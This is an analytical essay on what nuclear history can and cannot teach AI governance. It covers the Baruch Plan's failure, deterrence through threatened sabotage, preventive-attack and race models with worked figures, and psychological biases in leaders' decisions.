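*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, by Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint archive and the web for articles and policy reports in English. She kept those that were mainly about AI risk or governance, drew explicitly on the nuclear case and made recommendations about AI, then looked for more in their reference lists. Requiring recommendations is reasonable in a review of lessons, but it creates a selection effect, because a historian who studied the same events and concluded that they have no lessons for AI would probably be left out.

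The works address four problems. Some study the early years of nuclear technology, when nobody knew how to govern it. Others are about strategy between rival states, including one that proposes deterring a bid for superintelligence by threatening sabotage. Many discuss international institutions and treaties, often using the IAEA as a model. The newest works cover domestic safety and draw on the regulation of nuclear power stations and the law on who pays for accidents.

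Scholars differ on how well secrecy worked in the early nuclear period. Before anyone had built a bomb, the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade his colleagues to keep their work on fission secret. Grace (2015), one of the works Hatz reviews, finds that Szilard had limited or ambiguous success at best, though his efforts probably contributed to later censorship and made physicists more aware of how others might use their research. Ord (2022) is more pessimistic about secrecy because Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its security. He concludes that AI developers should not put off safety work until just before they build a powerful system, since their ideas would leak and rivals would be close behind.

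Ord's inference holds up fairly well when we examine the conditions it depends on. Nuclear ideas leaked because many people knew them and a rival badly wanted them, and AI research is more international and public than atomic research was. However, the Soviet Union still needed four years after Hiroshima to test a bomb. Building one took materials and factories as well as knowledge, and a country that knows how to build advanced AI but is short of advanced chips could be in a similar position.

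Hatz's central finding is that nuclear history can help people think about AI even where the two technologies differ greatly. It supplies concepts, such as deterrence and strategic stability, and warnings about policies that failed. It also helps policymakers imagine a wider range of options, because governments once seriously discussed giving an international body control of the world's most dangerous technology.

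These uses differ in how much they help predict decisions. Concepts help a researcher decide what to look for, but "deterrence" can't be used to predict anything about AI until someone shows that each side can hurt the other and that both know it. The radical plans of the 1940s are a reason not to treat an equally radical AI plan as impossible, but they are little evidence of whether governments would adopt it. Warnings help most but also need the most evidence, because each contains a claim about what made a government act as it did. Hatz is right that a difference between the cases can be a lesson in itself, but we have to know what the original policy depended on before we can tell which differences matter.

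### Why the Baruch Plan failed

AI researchers probably discuss the failure of the Baruch Plan of 1946 more than any other warning from nuclear history. Before them, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* presented the failure as a lesson for American officials preparing for SALT II, the second round of strategic arms talks with the Soviet Union.

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the history of the Baruch Plan. In March 1946, a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that a United Nations authority control all raw materials for atomic energy and carry out every dangerous nuclear activity itself. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the proposal relied more on American and Soviet cooperation than on punishment. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President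 Truman chose to negotiate at the UN, made the proposal harsher. He wanted swift punishment for violators, no Security Council veto on atomic matters, and a survey of Soviet resources as a first step.

Baruch presented his plan on 14 June, saying, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries ban atomic weapons, destroy existing ones within three months and keep the veto. Only the United States had atomic weapons at the time. In December ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

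The order of the steps is one explanation for the failure. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards, its secrets about its research and about its uranium, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to go on with the game. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), whom Hatz reviews, draw the lesson that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Gromyko's proposal reversed the order, and the Americans found it just as unacceptable, which supports the more general lesson that a government may refuse to go first whether it is ahead or behind. This could easily happen with AI, although no country has a monopoly like the American one of 1946. But negotiators can change the order of steps, so the explanation helps predict whether a particular plan will fail, not whether every plan will.

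Inspection was harder to fix. Inspectors with enough access to reassure Washington would also have learned which sites to bomb, and Stalin opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil in any case. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any scheme that would have satisfied both sides. AI seems to pose the same problem, perhaps in a worse form. Inspectors who could establish what a data centre was being used to train might also learn how to copy or sabotage the system. Baker (2023), whose work Hatz also reviews, thinks the problem might be manageable if inspectors concentrate on chips and governments develop the methods in advance. If he is right, the 1946 negotiations are a weaker guide to what governments would accept for AI.

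Perhaps neither government wanted an agreement. Stalin was fully committed to building his own bomb after August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Many American officials thought they needed the bomb to defend Europe and expected to keep their monopoly for years. In 1948 General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, called the comparison between Soviet and American industry "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation". By mid-1946 the American government was negotiating only for propaganda.

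Studying the nuclear talks of 1946 can suggest that a government confident of staying ahead will see little reason to bargain, though it can't reveal what Donald Trump and Xi Jinping want. There is some sign of this reluctance today. Ferguson (2026) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that Trump postponed an order on government reviews of advanced AI models in May 2026, saying that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that. The United States still agreed to a dialogue with China in September. But governments also talked for months in 1946, so talks are weak evidence that either side will give anything up.

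*Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, blames the failure of early efforts to put nuclear weapons under international control on countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the Soviet Union also cared about its sovereignty when it signed the SALT agreements, though those required far less. Some historians emphasise the quarrels over Poland, Germany and Iran, which made each side trust the other less. Zaidi and Dafoe thought in 2021 that today's great powers had less directly opposed interests than the early Cold War rivals and knew more about each other. Anyone relying on that judgement now would have to check whether it still holds.

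Of the possible causes of the Baruch Plan's failure, the negotiators' vanity and confusion are the most likely to recur in AI negotiations. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's plan. He fought hardest over the veto, which hardly mattered, since other countries could still have gone to war against a violator whatever the Security Council decided. But Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking would have saved the plan, so these failings may have made little difference to the result.

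They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. If so, correcting any one fault would not have led to success, and the case doesn't show that a fairer plan for AI would work. It is also hard to tell which causes would have been enough by themselves, because they were all present at once.

This seems to conflict with their warning that the period is a single observation, in which one large shock could have changed the outcome. Both claims can be true if small changes, such as better-informed negotiators, would not have prevented the failure but large ones could have. One historian has speculated, for instance, that Stalin's successors might have been more accommodating if he had died in late 1945. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore advise readers to learn less from the outcome than from the decisions along the way. For example, Secretary of State James Byrnes took a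 hard line until he found that the bomb was not helping him in talks with the Soviets, then supported international control. There are many such decisions, but the same few people made most of them, and historians know much less about the Soviet ones.

### The objection that AI is a general-purpose technology

Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy rather than a weapon, while the most important geopolitical use of splitting the atom is the bomb. They add that a bomb requires plutonium or enriched uranium, which other countries can withhold. The closest AI equivalent is advanced chips, and smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of them to China. They also argue that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI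 increases gradually as it performs better.

The difference in materials is a serious problem for proposals to create an IAEA for AI. Horowitz and Kahn describe the system for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. They expect Chinese firms to catch up in chipmaking eventually, and they think slightly older, freely available models may be good enough for most business and military purposes.

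Hatz answers such critics by pointing out that a historical case can provide concepts and warnings, and widen the imagination, without closely resembling AI. She does not claim that this justifies the proposed agency, and she counts the difficulty of copying the IAEA among the lessons. But whether AI is a general-purpose technology matters only for some lessons, and it can make a lesson stronger. In 1946 the economic value of atomic energy was still uncertain, so countries had little industry to lose by accepting international control. AI is already a major commercial technology, so countries would give up more by accepting control, and inspectors would see business secrets as well as military ones. If governments rejected control in 1946 because it exposed them too much, we should expect them to resist it more strongly for AI. The objection therefore weakens hopeful lessons from the IAEA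 more than pessimistic ones from the Baruch Plan.

The two technologies are also alike in some ways. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence, if anyone builds it, might give its maker a lasting advantage, much as a country's first nuclear weapon transforms its position. Röhrlich points out that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons began with disagreement about where peaceful use ended. Governments had to negotiate that boundary, and they would have to do the same for AI.

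### Does AI need its own Hiroshima?

A popular argument holds that Hiroshima shocked governments into controlling nuclear weapons, and that they will not control AI without a similar shock. The Modern War Institute at West Point gives reasons to think that no such shock will come. Everyone could immediately see what the bomb had done, but even a powerful AI system might take years to change the world. It may also be hard to know when a rival has built one. After the Soviet test of 1949, British and American aircraft collected radioactive samples on paper filters, and some senior American officials still did not want to believe that their monopoly was over. There is unlikely to be a comparable way to detect superintelligence.

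AI has had no Hiroshima, but it is doubtful that the shock of Hiroshima convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Röhrlich calls that account "too simple". Several leading figures of the time thought they could not stop the spread, and the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade to create. President Eisenhower had other motives when he proposed the IAEA in 1953. He wanted to make nuclear technology acceptable despite its risks and to draw attention away from its military side. The bombing of Japan also sped up the Soviet nuclear programme. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the number of nuclear weapons rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

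Hiroshima may have changed the range of proposals that officials would consider. When the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt to seek international control in 1944, he only made the president wonder whether he was a security risk. Within eight months of the bombing, a State Department committee had a detailed plan for international control. But this change could have had other causes, since the war had just ended, governments were already founding new international organisations, and atomic scientists had formed a powerful lobby.

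An AI catastrophe might produce radical proposals within months, but the nuclear case gives little reason to expect a treaty to follow quickly. A catastrophe is also not always necessary for international cooperation. Röhrlich notes that countries founded the International Telegraph Union in 1865 because the telegraph, then a new technology, required agreements across borders.

### A test for a proposed analogy

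Readers can test a historical analogy for AI in five steps:

1. Restate the lesson as a causal claim about a decision: in the earlier case, this condition led these people to do that.
2. Look for other explanations, and ask whether they would have made the same decision without the condition.
3. List what the causal relation depended on, and look for current evidence that AI shares it. Set aside all other similarities and differences.
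4. Where something relevant differs, work out whether the difference weakens the lesson or strengthens it.
5. Look for a case in which the same condition led to a different decision, and find out what else had changed.

Ferguson draws parallels with the nuclear rivalry of the late 1950s and early 1960s to argue for a new détente based on AI arms control. As a prediction, his analogy assumes that a dangerous race led the two superpowers to limit their weapons. The fifth step raises a difficulty, because the superpowers were already dangerous rivals in 1946 and agreed on no limits. By the late 1960s they had been through the Cuban Missile Crisis, and each could destroy the other. Boudreaux and colleagues think this shared vulnerability made the Non-Proliferation Treaty possible, and they doubt that the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until they share an understanding of what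 stability would mean. Ferguson may be right that governments should seek a détente, but to predict that they will, we would need evidence that Washington and Beijing each feel threatened by an AI race even when they think they are winning it.

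## What do theories of war and arms races predict for AI?

Many theories of war start from what governments fear, so it matters whether the US and Chinese governments feel threatened by an AI race. Theorists ask what a government would do, given what it wants, what it can do and what it believes about its rival, which lets them say something about situations that have never arisen. But every prediction depends on assumptions about what leaders believe, and for AI the crucial beliefs are about a technology that does not exist yet.

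### How fear leads to arms races and wars

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make a rival less safe. The rival responds in kind, and both may end up in more danger even though neither wanted to fight. Europe before the First World War is an example. Germany enlarged its army in 1913 because it feared a war against France and Russia together. France responded by lengthening military service from two years to three, and in 1914 Russia approved a programme to greatly enlarge its army by 1917. Each government could call its measures defensive, but each had more to fear after all three had acted.

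Jervis argued in a 1978 article that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI probably meets the second condition, because a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a system to design drugs or to break into military networks. Analysts disagree about whether AI will favour attackers. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that it could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence good enough that a rival's nuclear weapons no longer deter anyone. Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such systems even if superintelligence designed them. But a government that wrongly feared a disarming attack might still be quick to attack in a crisis.

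AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, and tests of what it can do are often inaccurate. Rendall and colleagues point out that two governments could therefore go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning.

A leader who expects to be weaker later may prefer to fight a preventive war now. In the spring of 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, told the foreign minister that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years and that Germany should fight while it could still win. We know this from the minister's later account, and historians still dispute how much this argument influenced Germany's decisions that July. The example still shows why reassurance may fail to prevent such a war, since even a sincere Russian promise of peace in 1914 would not have bound a stronger Russia in 1917.

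### When would a leader attack a rival's AI project?

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, apply this reasoning to AGI. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, quotes the four variables from the version RAND published later:

- the characteristics of the expected shift in the balance of power
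- how effective each way of preventing the shift would be
- what each would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, including a conflict in which the rival makes extreme demands once it is stronger

A simple formula combines these variables. Let L be the loss a leader expects if a stronger rival turns on his country, q the chance that it would, p the chance that an attack now would prevent this, and K the loss his country would suffer by attacking. Attacking is worthwhile only if p × q × L is greater than K. With invented values of 100 for L, 0.5 for q, 0.4 for p and 30 for K, an attack would prevent an expected loss of 20 but cause a loss of 30, so the leader holds back. If he becomes convinced that the rival is bent on domination and raises q to 0.9, the expected loss prevented rises to 36 and he orders the attack. Because p, q and L are multiplied, a low enough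 value for any one of them prevents an attack, even when the other two are high.

Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It is highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. These beliefs do not have to be true to raise the risk. A leader could start a war over an advantage that AGI would never have provided, or ignore a real one. Clark notes that if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack.

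*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* also finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. An earlier working paper version made this claim about preventive war rather than preventive attacks. The finding differs from the common picture, in which a state that has fallen behind bombs the leader's data centres. One plausible reason is that a state with AGI would know what the technology could do, while a state without it would have to risk war based on a forecast. However, the finding rests on reasoning about three scenarios, and there are no past cases to check it against.

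*International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that it is easy to overstate the advantage of having AGI first, because armies adapt quickly under pressure and AGI would face many of the obstacles that already make it hard to defeat a great power decisively. If policymakers accepted this, they would have less reason to race in secret. Analysts disagree about what AGI would do, but both sides expect leaders to act on their beliefs about it.

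RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that uncertainty about what AGI will bring might make the pressure to act especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks while nobody can tell how large or how near the danger is. Both responses are plausible, so we can't predict a decision just from knowing that leaders are uncertain. We would also need to know how a particular leader responds to uncertainty.

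It is hard to judge whether an attack worked, even afterwards. In 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor. Iraq then turned to enriching uranium in secret, part of a programme that surprised inspectors in 1991. An attack on a data centre could likewise destroy its target but leave the attacker knowing less about the rival's work, particularly since software is much easier to move than a reactor.

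A war over AI might begin with a crisis over Taiwan rather than an attack on a data centre. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, and China and the United States already dispute its status. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into a war. Historians might then find it hard to say whether AI had caused the war.

### Would states deter one another by threatening sabotage?

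In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of preventive attack could keep the peace. If a state made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and knowing this would deter the state from trying. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which any nuclear attack would bring nuclear retaliation. They think the leading AI states are already in this position, although keeping it stable could require care.

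Deterrence requires rivals to have a motive for sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals would have one whether a state's superintelligence project succeeded or failed, because a state that controlled superintelligence could dominate them and a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone. Rivals must also be able to detect the project in time and disable it. Hendrycks and colleagues consider sabotage relatively easy, with methods ranging from covert interference with training to strikes on data centres. Finally, the threat must be credible, which means the racing state must believe that its rivals would carry it out despite the danger of a wider war.

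They cite two cases as evidence that leaders contemplate such attacks. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. These cases show that people discuss preventive strikes. But governments decided against attacking both times, and the possibility of an American strike did not deter China from testing its first bomb in 1964.

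Critics doubt that the threat would be credible or that sabotage would work. Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether cyberattacks would succeed, and they cite Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's essay "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work". Bombing a data centre could also start a nuclear war. A supporter of MAIM could reply that the United States took that risk in the Cuban Missile Crisis. Rendall and colleagues accept that a government might take it again, so their doubts apply mainly to the period before the danger is obvious, but once it is obvious, it might be too late for sabotage.

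MAIM also requires harder judgements than nuclear deterrence does. Nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable attack, whereas under MAIM a government would have to act beforehand, on an estimate of what a rival's project was about to achieve. Such estimates can be badly wrong, as American intelligence was about both Soviet missiles and Iraqi weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest making data centres more transparent, having each side tell its rivals clearly how it would escalate, and building data centres far from cities. These measures should reduce mistakes and casualties, but transparency brings back the inspection problem that troubled the negotiators of 1946.

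The sharpest disagreement is over whether AI projects should be vulnerable. MAIM works only if they are, because threats to disable an AI project cannot deter it if nobody can carry them out. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersing, hardening and duplicating data centres so that attacking them achieves little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience over trying to win the race or slow it down. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance, as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

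The choice depends partly on whether one fears a successful bid for domination more than a war to stop it. MAIM could also undermine itself, because a government that believed in it would expect attacks on its own data centres and have good reason to protect them. The deterrent would weaken as each side did so. The best answer to this problem may be the Cold War treaty of 1972, in which the superpowers limited missile defences and deliberately left themselves vulnerable. It shows that governments can agree to remain exposed, although by then each superpower could destroy the other and both knew it.

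Recent coverage of a think-tank report offers some evidence of how talk of attacking data centres sounds to the country that owns them. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, examines how AGI could affect competition between the United States and China. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* described the options that the report's author, Jacob Stokes, considers if China develops AGI first. They include sabotage and cyberattacks, which he thinks might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and bombing, which he calls the most dangerous. TechRadar presented the bombing option as a proposal and said the report suggests that AGI is inevitable, although the report doesn't judge whether or when AGI will emerge.

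In China, Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers?* called such talk "indistinguishable from terrorism" and warned that the ideas might become official American policy. A newspaper editorial does not show what Chinese leaders privately concluded, and a threat can anger people and still deter them. But the episode is a warning for a strategy that relies on clear communication, because the American press had presented a think tank's list of options as a proposal and the Chinese press had treated it as a sign of hostile intentions.

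### The danger that both rivals share

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in an AI race: defeat by a rival, war and loss of control. Loss of control has no close equivalent in conventional conflict, because the winner of an ordinary arms race at least controls its own weapons. It is also the only one of the three dangers in which the state that finished first would lose along with everyone else.

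They give several reasons to think that racing makes loss of control more likely. Developing AGI is faster and easier without regard for safety, so a racing state is tempted to neglect it. The state also has less time for safety research, moves money and people away from it, and finds it harder to cooperate with its rival. Even governments that want to be careful will disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious of them may decide the outcome for all. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind, much as some people in the Cold War said they would rather be dead than communist.

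The shared danger also gives rivals a reason to help each other, because no state benefits when its rival loses control of a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and they expect states to have a similar incentive to share solutions for AI. But the comparison is imperfect, because a method that makes an AI system easier to control may also make it more useful, while a permissive action link does not make a warhead more powerful. A government might therefore keep the AI method to itself.

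Fear of losing control of AI can also lead to war. If a rival's project could endanger everyone, a government might attack it even if it trusted the rival's intentions. Convincing leaders that superintelligence is dangerous could therefore make them more willing to use force abroad, as well as more careful with their own AI projects.

Rendall and colleagues argue that disbelief may lower the risk of preventive war while leading states to underestimate the risk of rogue AI, but the effect depends on what a leader disbelieves. The most worrying leader would be one who believes in the power of superintelligence but not in the danger of losing control of it, because he would want to win, fear his rival's success and see little need for caution. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and say that his administration has shown little concern about whether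 superintelligence would have the right aims, though a slogan is weak evidence of what he believes.

### A simple race, worked through

We can use formal models to calculate how much such beliefs matter. The following example uses invented numbers. A rival is certain to race, and a leader must decide whether to join in. Winning is worth 10 to her, losing −10, and a catastrophe that ruins both countries −100. If only the rival races, there is a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe; if catastrophe is avoided, the rival wins. If both race, their haste changes the risk of catastrophe to r; if catastrophe is avoided, each is equally likely to win.

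If she stays out, she can expect

0.95 × (−10) + 0.05 × (−100) = −14.5.

If she joins, she can expect

(1 − r) × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10)) + r × (−100) = −100r.

The first leader should join only if r is below 14.5 per cent. A second leader, who puts catastrophe at −30, expects −11 from staying out and −30r from joining, so he should join if r is below about 37 per cent. If both think that the joint risk is 20 per cent, the first stays out and the second joins. They choose differently only because they disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be, since they agree on the facts and on the value of winning.

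The threshold never falls below 5 per cent, however bad the catastrophe. With catastrophe valued at −1,000, it is still about 6 per cent, because the rival's project is dangerous whatever she does. Someone who believed that joining would reduce the risk to less than 5 per cent should therefore join, however much she dreaded a catastrophe. Aschenbrenner's argument that an American lead would leave time to get safety right follows this logic. Whether he is right depends on the empirical question of whether a second racer makes catastrophe more or less likely.

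But the rival may not be certain to race. Suppose that a mutual pause is worth 0 to each side, that a state racing alone would face the same 5 per cent risk, and that the joint risk is 8 per cent. With catastrophe at −100, racing alone is worth 0.95 × 10 − 5 = 4.5, more than a mutual pause, and racing is also the better reply to a rival who races. Both sides therefore race and can expect −8 each, although both would have preferred a mutual pause. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither side could rely on the other's promise to pause, because each would gain by breaking it.

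If both leaders value a catastrophe at −200, racing alone is worth −0.5, so pausing is the best reply to a pause. Racing is still the best reply to racing, since it gives −16 and pausing gives −19.5. Each side now wants to do whatever the other does, so inspections that prove the other side has paused could be enough to end the race. Diplomats deciding whether verification is worth the effort would need to know which of these situations they are in, which in this example depends only on how bad both leaders think a catastrophe would be.

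### When would a moratorium be in a state's interest?

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is an influential early model of an AI race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues write in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that the model shows how competitors skimp on safety to get ahead, and how knowing too much about a rival's progress makes this worse. This complicates plans to make data centres more transparent. Transparency may calm a rival by showing that you have paused, but it may also encourage the rival to cut corners if it shows that you are just ahead.

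Roussel and colleagues change that model in two important ways. States choose only whether to race or pause, and the loss from a catastrophe can exceed the gain from winning. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W, and a catastrophe −C. W is the winner's advantage, so W = 1 means the winner takes everything. The chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent if the winner raced and zero if it paused, but pausing makes a state less likely to win.

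When both states make the same choice, the leading state's chance of winning is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is its lead and σ is the amount of uncertainty. Racing against a rival that has paused multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^B, where B = 0.15 ÷ σ. For equal rivals with σ = 0.1, this raises the chance from 50 to about 82 per cent.

From these assumptions Roussel and colleagues derive how bad a catastrophe must be before pausing pays. Let Q be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. Pausing is the better reply to a rival that pauses if

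C ≥ (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × Q − 1,

and to a rival that races if

C ≥ (0.85W ÷ 0.15) × (e^B − 1) × Q − 1.

The table gives the thresholds for several sets of assumptions.

| Situation | C at which pausing pays if the rival pauses | C at which pausing pays if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal rivals, W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Equal rivals, W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
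| State with a lead of 0.2, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | Always | 1.4 |
| State behind by 0.2, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

The equal rivals in the first row both race if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, and both pause if it is more than 8.9 times as bad. In between, each prefers to do what the other does, as in the example with catastrophe at −200. The gap between the thresholds is wide because pausing alone achieves little. If the rival races, pausing cuts the risk of catastrophe only from 15 to about 12 per cent, since the rival will probably win anyway, and cuts the state's own chance of winning from 50 to 18 per cent.

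The prediction changes when one state is ahead. A state with a lead of 0.2 would win 88 per cent of the time if both paused, so it has less reason to race. If C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, but the rival races because that raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. If C is above 3.6, both pause. On these assumptions, a mutual pause is easier to reach when one state has a clear lead than when the two are equal, provided that both take the danger seriously.

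The exact figures deserve little trust. Roussel and colleagues set the risk from racing at 15 per cent, which they considered a reasonable reading of expert surveys. In those surveys, median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 per cent, and many researchers give at least a 10 per cent chance to very bad outcomes. If the risk from racing were 5 per cent, the thresholds in the first row would be 2.9 and 5.2. The higher threshold falls because, in this model, a state that takes fewer risks also gains less speed, so a rival that pauses loses less.

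The model's pause is also milder than the prohibition that many campaigners want. If both states pause, one of them still builds a safe superintelligence, and equal rivals each have a 50 per cent chance of doing so. A ban that left nobody with superintelligence would be less attractive to a government that wanted it, so C would have to be higher before it accepted. The parameter σ determines how much the better-placed state can rely on its lead. Because one state always wins in the equations, σ does not really measure doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, which is how Roussel and colleagues describe it.

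They also acknowledge assuming that there are only two states, that each acts as a single person and chooses once, and that the race ends when one of them succeeds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give a reason to doubt the last assumption. They argue that several independent catastrophic risks would continue long after someone had built AGI, so winning would not end the danger. Leonard Dung is an author of that paper, the moratorium model and the work with Rendall, so agreement among the three is weaker support than agreement among separate teams would be.

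Other modellers also find that the shared danger can make cooperation possible. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, suggests that adding cumulative risks, such as misuse and proliferation, could create conditions for cooperation. Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of RAND explicitly base their model on the benefits and risks that leaders perceive, which makes clear that the modeller has to supply these perceptions.

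Roussel and colleagues try to show that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They cite open letters from researchers, a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans said AI threatens humanity's future, and the declaration on AI risk that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. This is evidence of growing concern, though two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence. But it doesn't show what value a president would give C. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is a threat might think losing control would be twice as bad as winning would be good, or twenty times as bad. Those answers can lead to opposite decisions for equal rivals in the first row of the table. A president who has never had to make the comparison may not have a settled answer.

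## Do experiments on bias apply to the people who decide?

A president who had never compared losing control of AI with losing an AI race might have to do so for the first time in a crisis. Psychologists have studied how people make such judgements under uncertainty and have found many biases, or systematic tendencies to err in one direction. But their participants are usually students or members of the public responding to imaginary situations, and presidents and chief executives may not make the same errors.

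### How an experiment isolates a bias

An experimenter can test on a small scale how one detail affects people's judgments. She writes two versions of a scenario that differ only in that detail and assigns people to them at random. In a large sample the two groups will be alike on average in age, politics and temperament, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the detail must be responsible. Historians cannot run this kind of test on past events, for example by repeating 1958 without Khrushchev's boasts to see whether the US Air Force would still have predicted hundreds of Soviet missiles.

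Suppose 400 people read that a rival is building a powerful AI system, and half of them also read that the rival's leader has boasted about it. If 60 per cent of that half favour a crash programme and only 45 per cent of the others do, the boast raised support by 15 points, give or take about 10. This effect may not be a bias, because a boast may be real evidence. To show a bias, the experimenter needs a task with a known right answer, or two questions that logically require the same answer.

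### Four biases and the scale of harm

In *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, McDermott (2026) applies four biases to nuclear deterrence and new technologies such as AI. Strategic stability means that rivals feel no pressure to strike first.

*Overconfidence* means being more confident than accurate. People find it easier to think of reasons they are right than reasons they are wrong, and they rarely get the quick, frequent feedback that makes weather forecasters good at predicting rain. In an experimental wargame that McDermott helped to run, overconfident players were more likely to attack. If two governments each believe their AI is superior to the other's, at least one is wrong, and both may take risks because of that belief.

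The *planning fallacy* is the tendency to expect one's own projects to take less time, cost less and succeed more often than similar past projects did. Some experiments suggest that people don't make this mistake when they predict how long other people's tasks will take. McDermott's example of the fallacy is Vladimir Putin, who expected to conquer Ukraine in three days. An AI company could make the same error about how long it needs to make a model safe.

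Under the *illusion of validity*, people trust predictions too much when they fit a coherent story. Scott Plous found that people thought a nuclear war following a conflict between NATO and the Soviet Union was more likely than a nuclear war of any kind. The first can't be more likely, because it is one way for the second to happen. A detailed story about how China will win the AI race could likewise seem more probable than the simple claim that it will win.

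In the *prominence effect*, people who have to justify a choice give nearly all the weight to the value that is easiest to defend. For leaders this is usually national security, so they can accept enormous harm to others for a small gain in safety at home. McDermott also argues that the consequences of nuclear war are too large for people to comprehend. This *insensitivity to the scale of harm* could also affect decisions about AI, because someone who cannot feel the difference between a million deaths and a billion will not take much more care to avoid the billion.

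McDermott's evidence that the biases exist is stronger than her evidence that they explain particular decisions. She chose Putin's invasion as an example after it had gone badly, and the example alone can't show that the planning fallacy caused his mistake, because he may instead have had bad intelligence.

### A leader who believes the country is behind

The best-known theory of choice under risk is prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. It holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, such as what they have now or what they expected to have. In its standard form, the value of a gain x is

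v(x) = x^0.88,

and the value of a loss of size x is

v(−x) = −2.25 × x^0.88.

The exponent is below 1, so each additional unit matters a little less than the one before. The weight of 2.25 makes a loss count more than twice as much as an equal gain.

Someone must choose between a sure loss of 50 and an even chance of losing 100 or nothing. The sure loss has a value of −2.25 × 50^0.88, or about −70. The gamble has a value of 0.5 × (−2.25 × 100^0.88), or about −65. Both options lose 50 on average, but the gamble feels less bad, so he takes it. With gains he would do the opposite, because a sure 50 is worth about 31 to him and an even chance of 100 only about 29.

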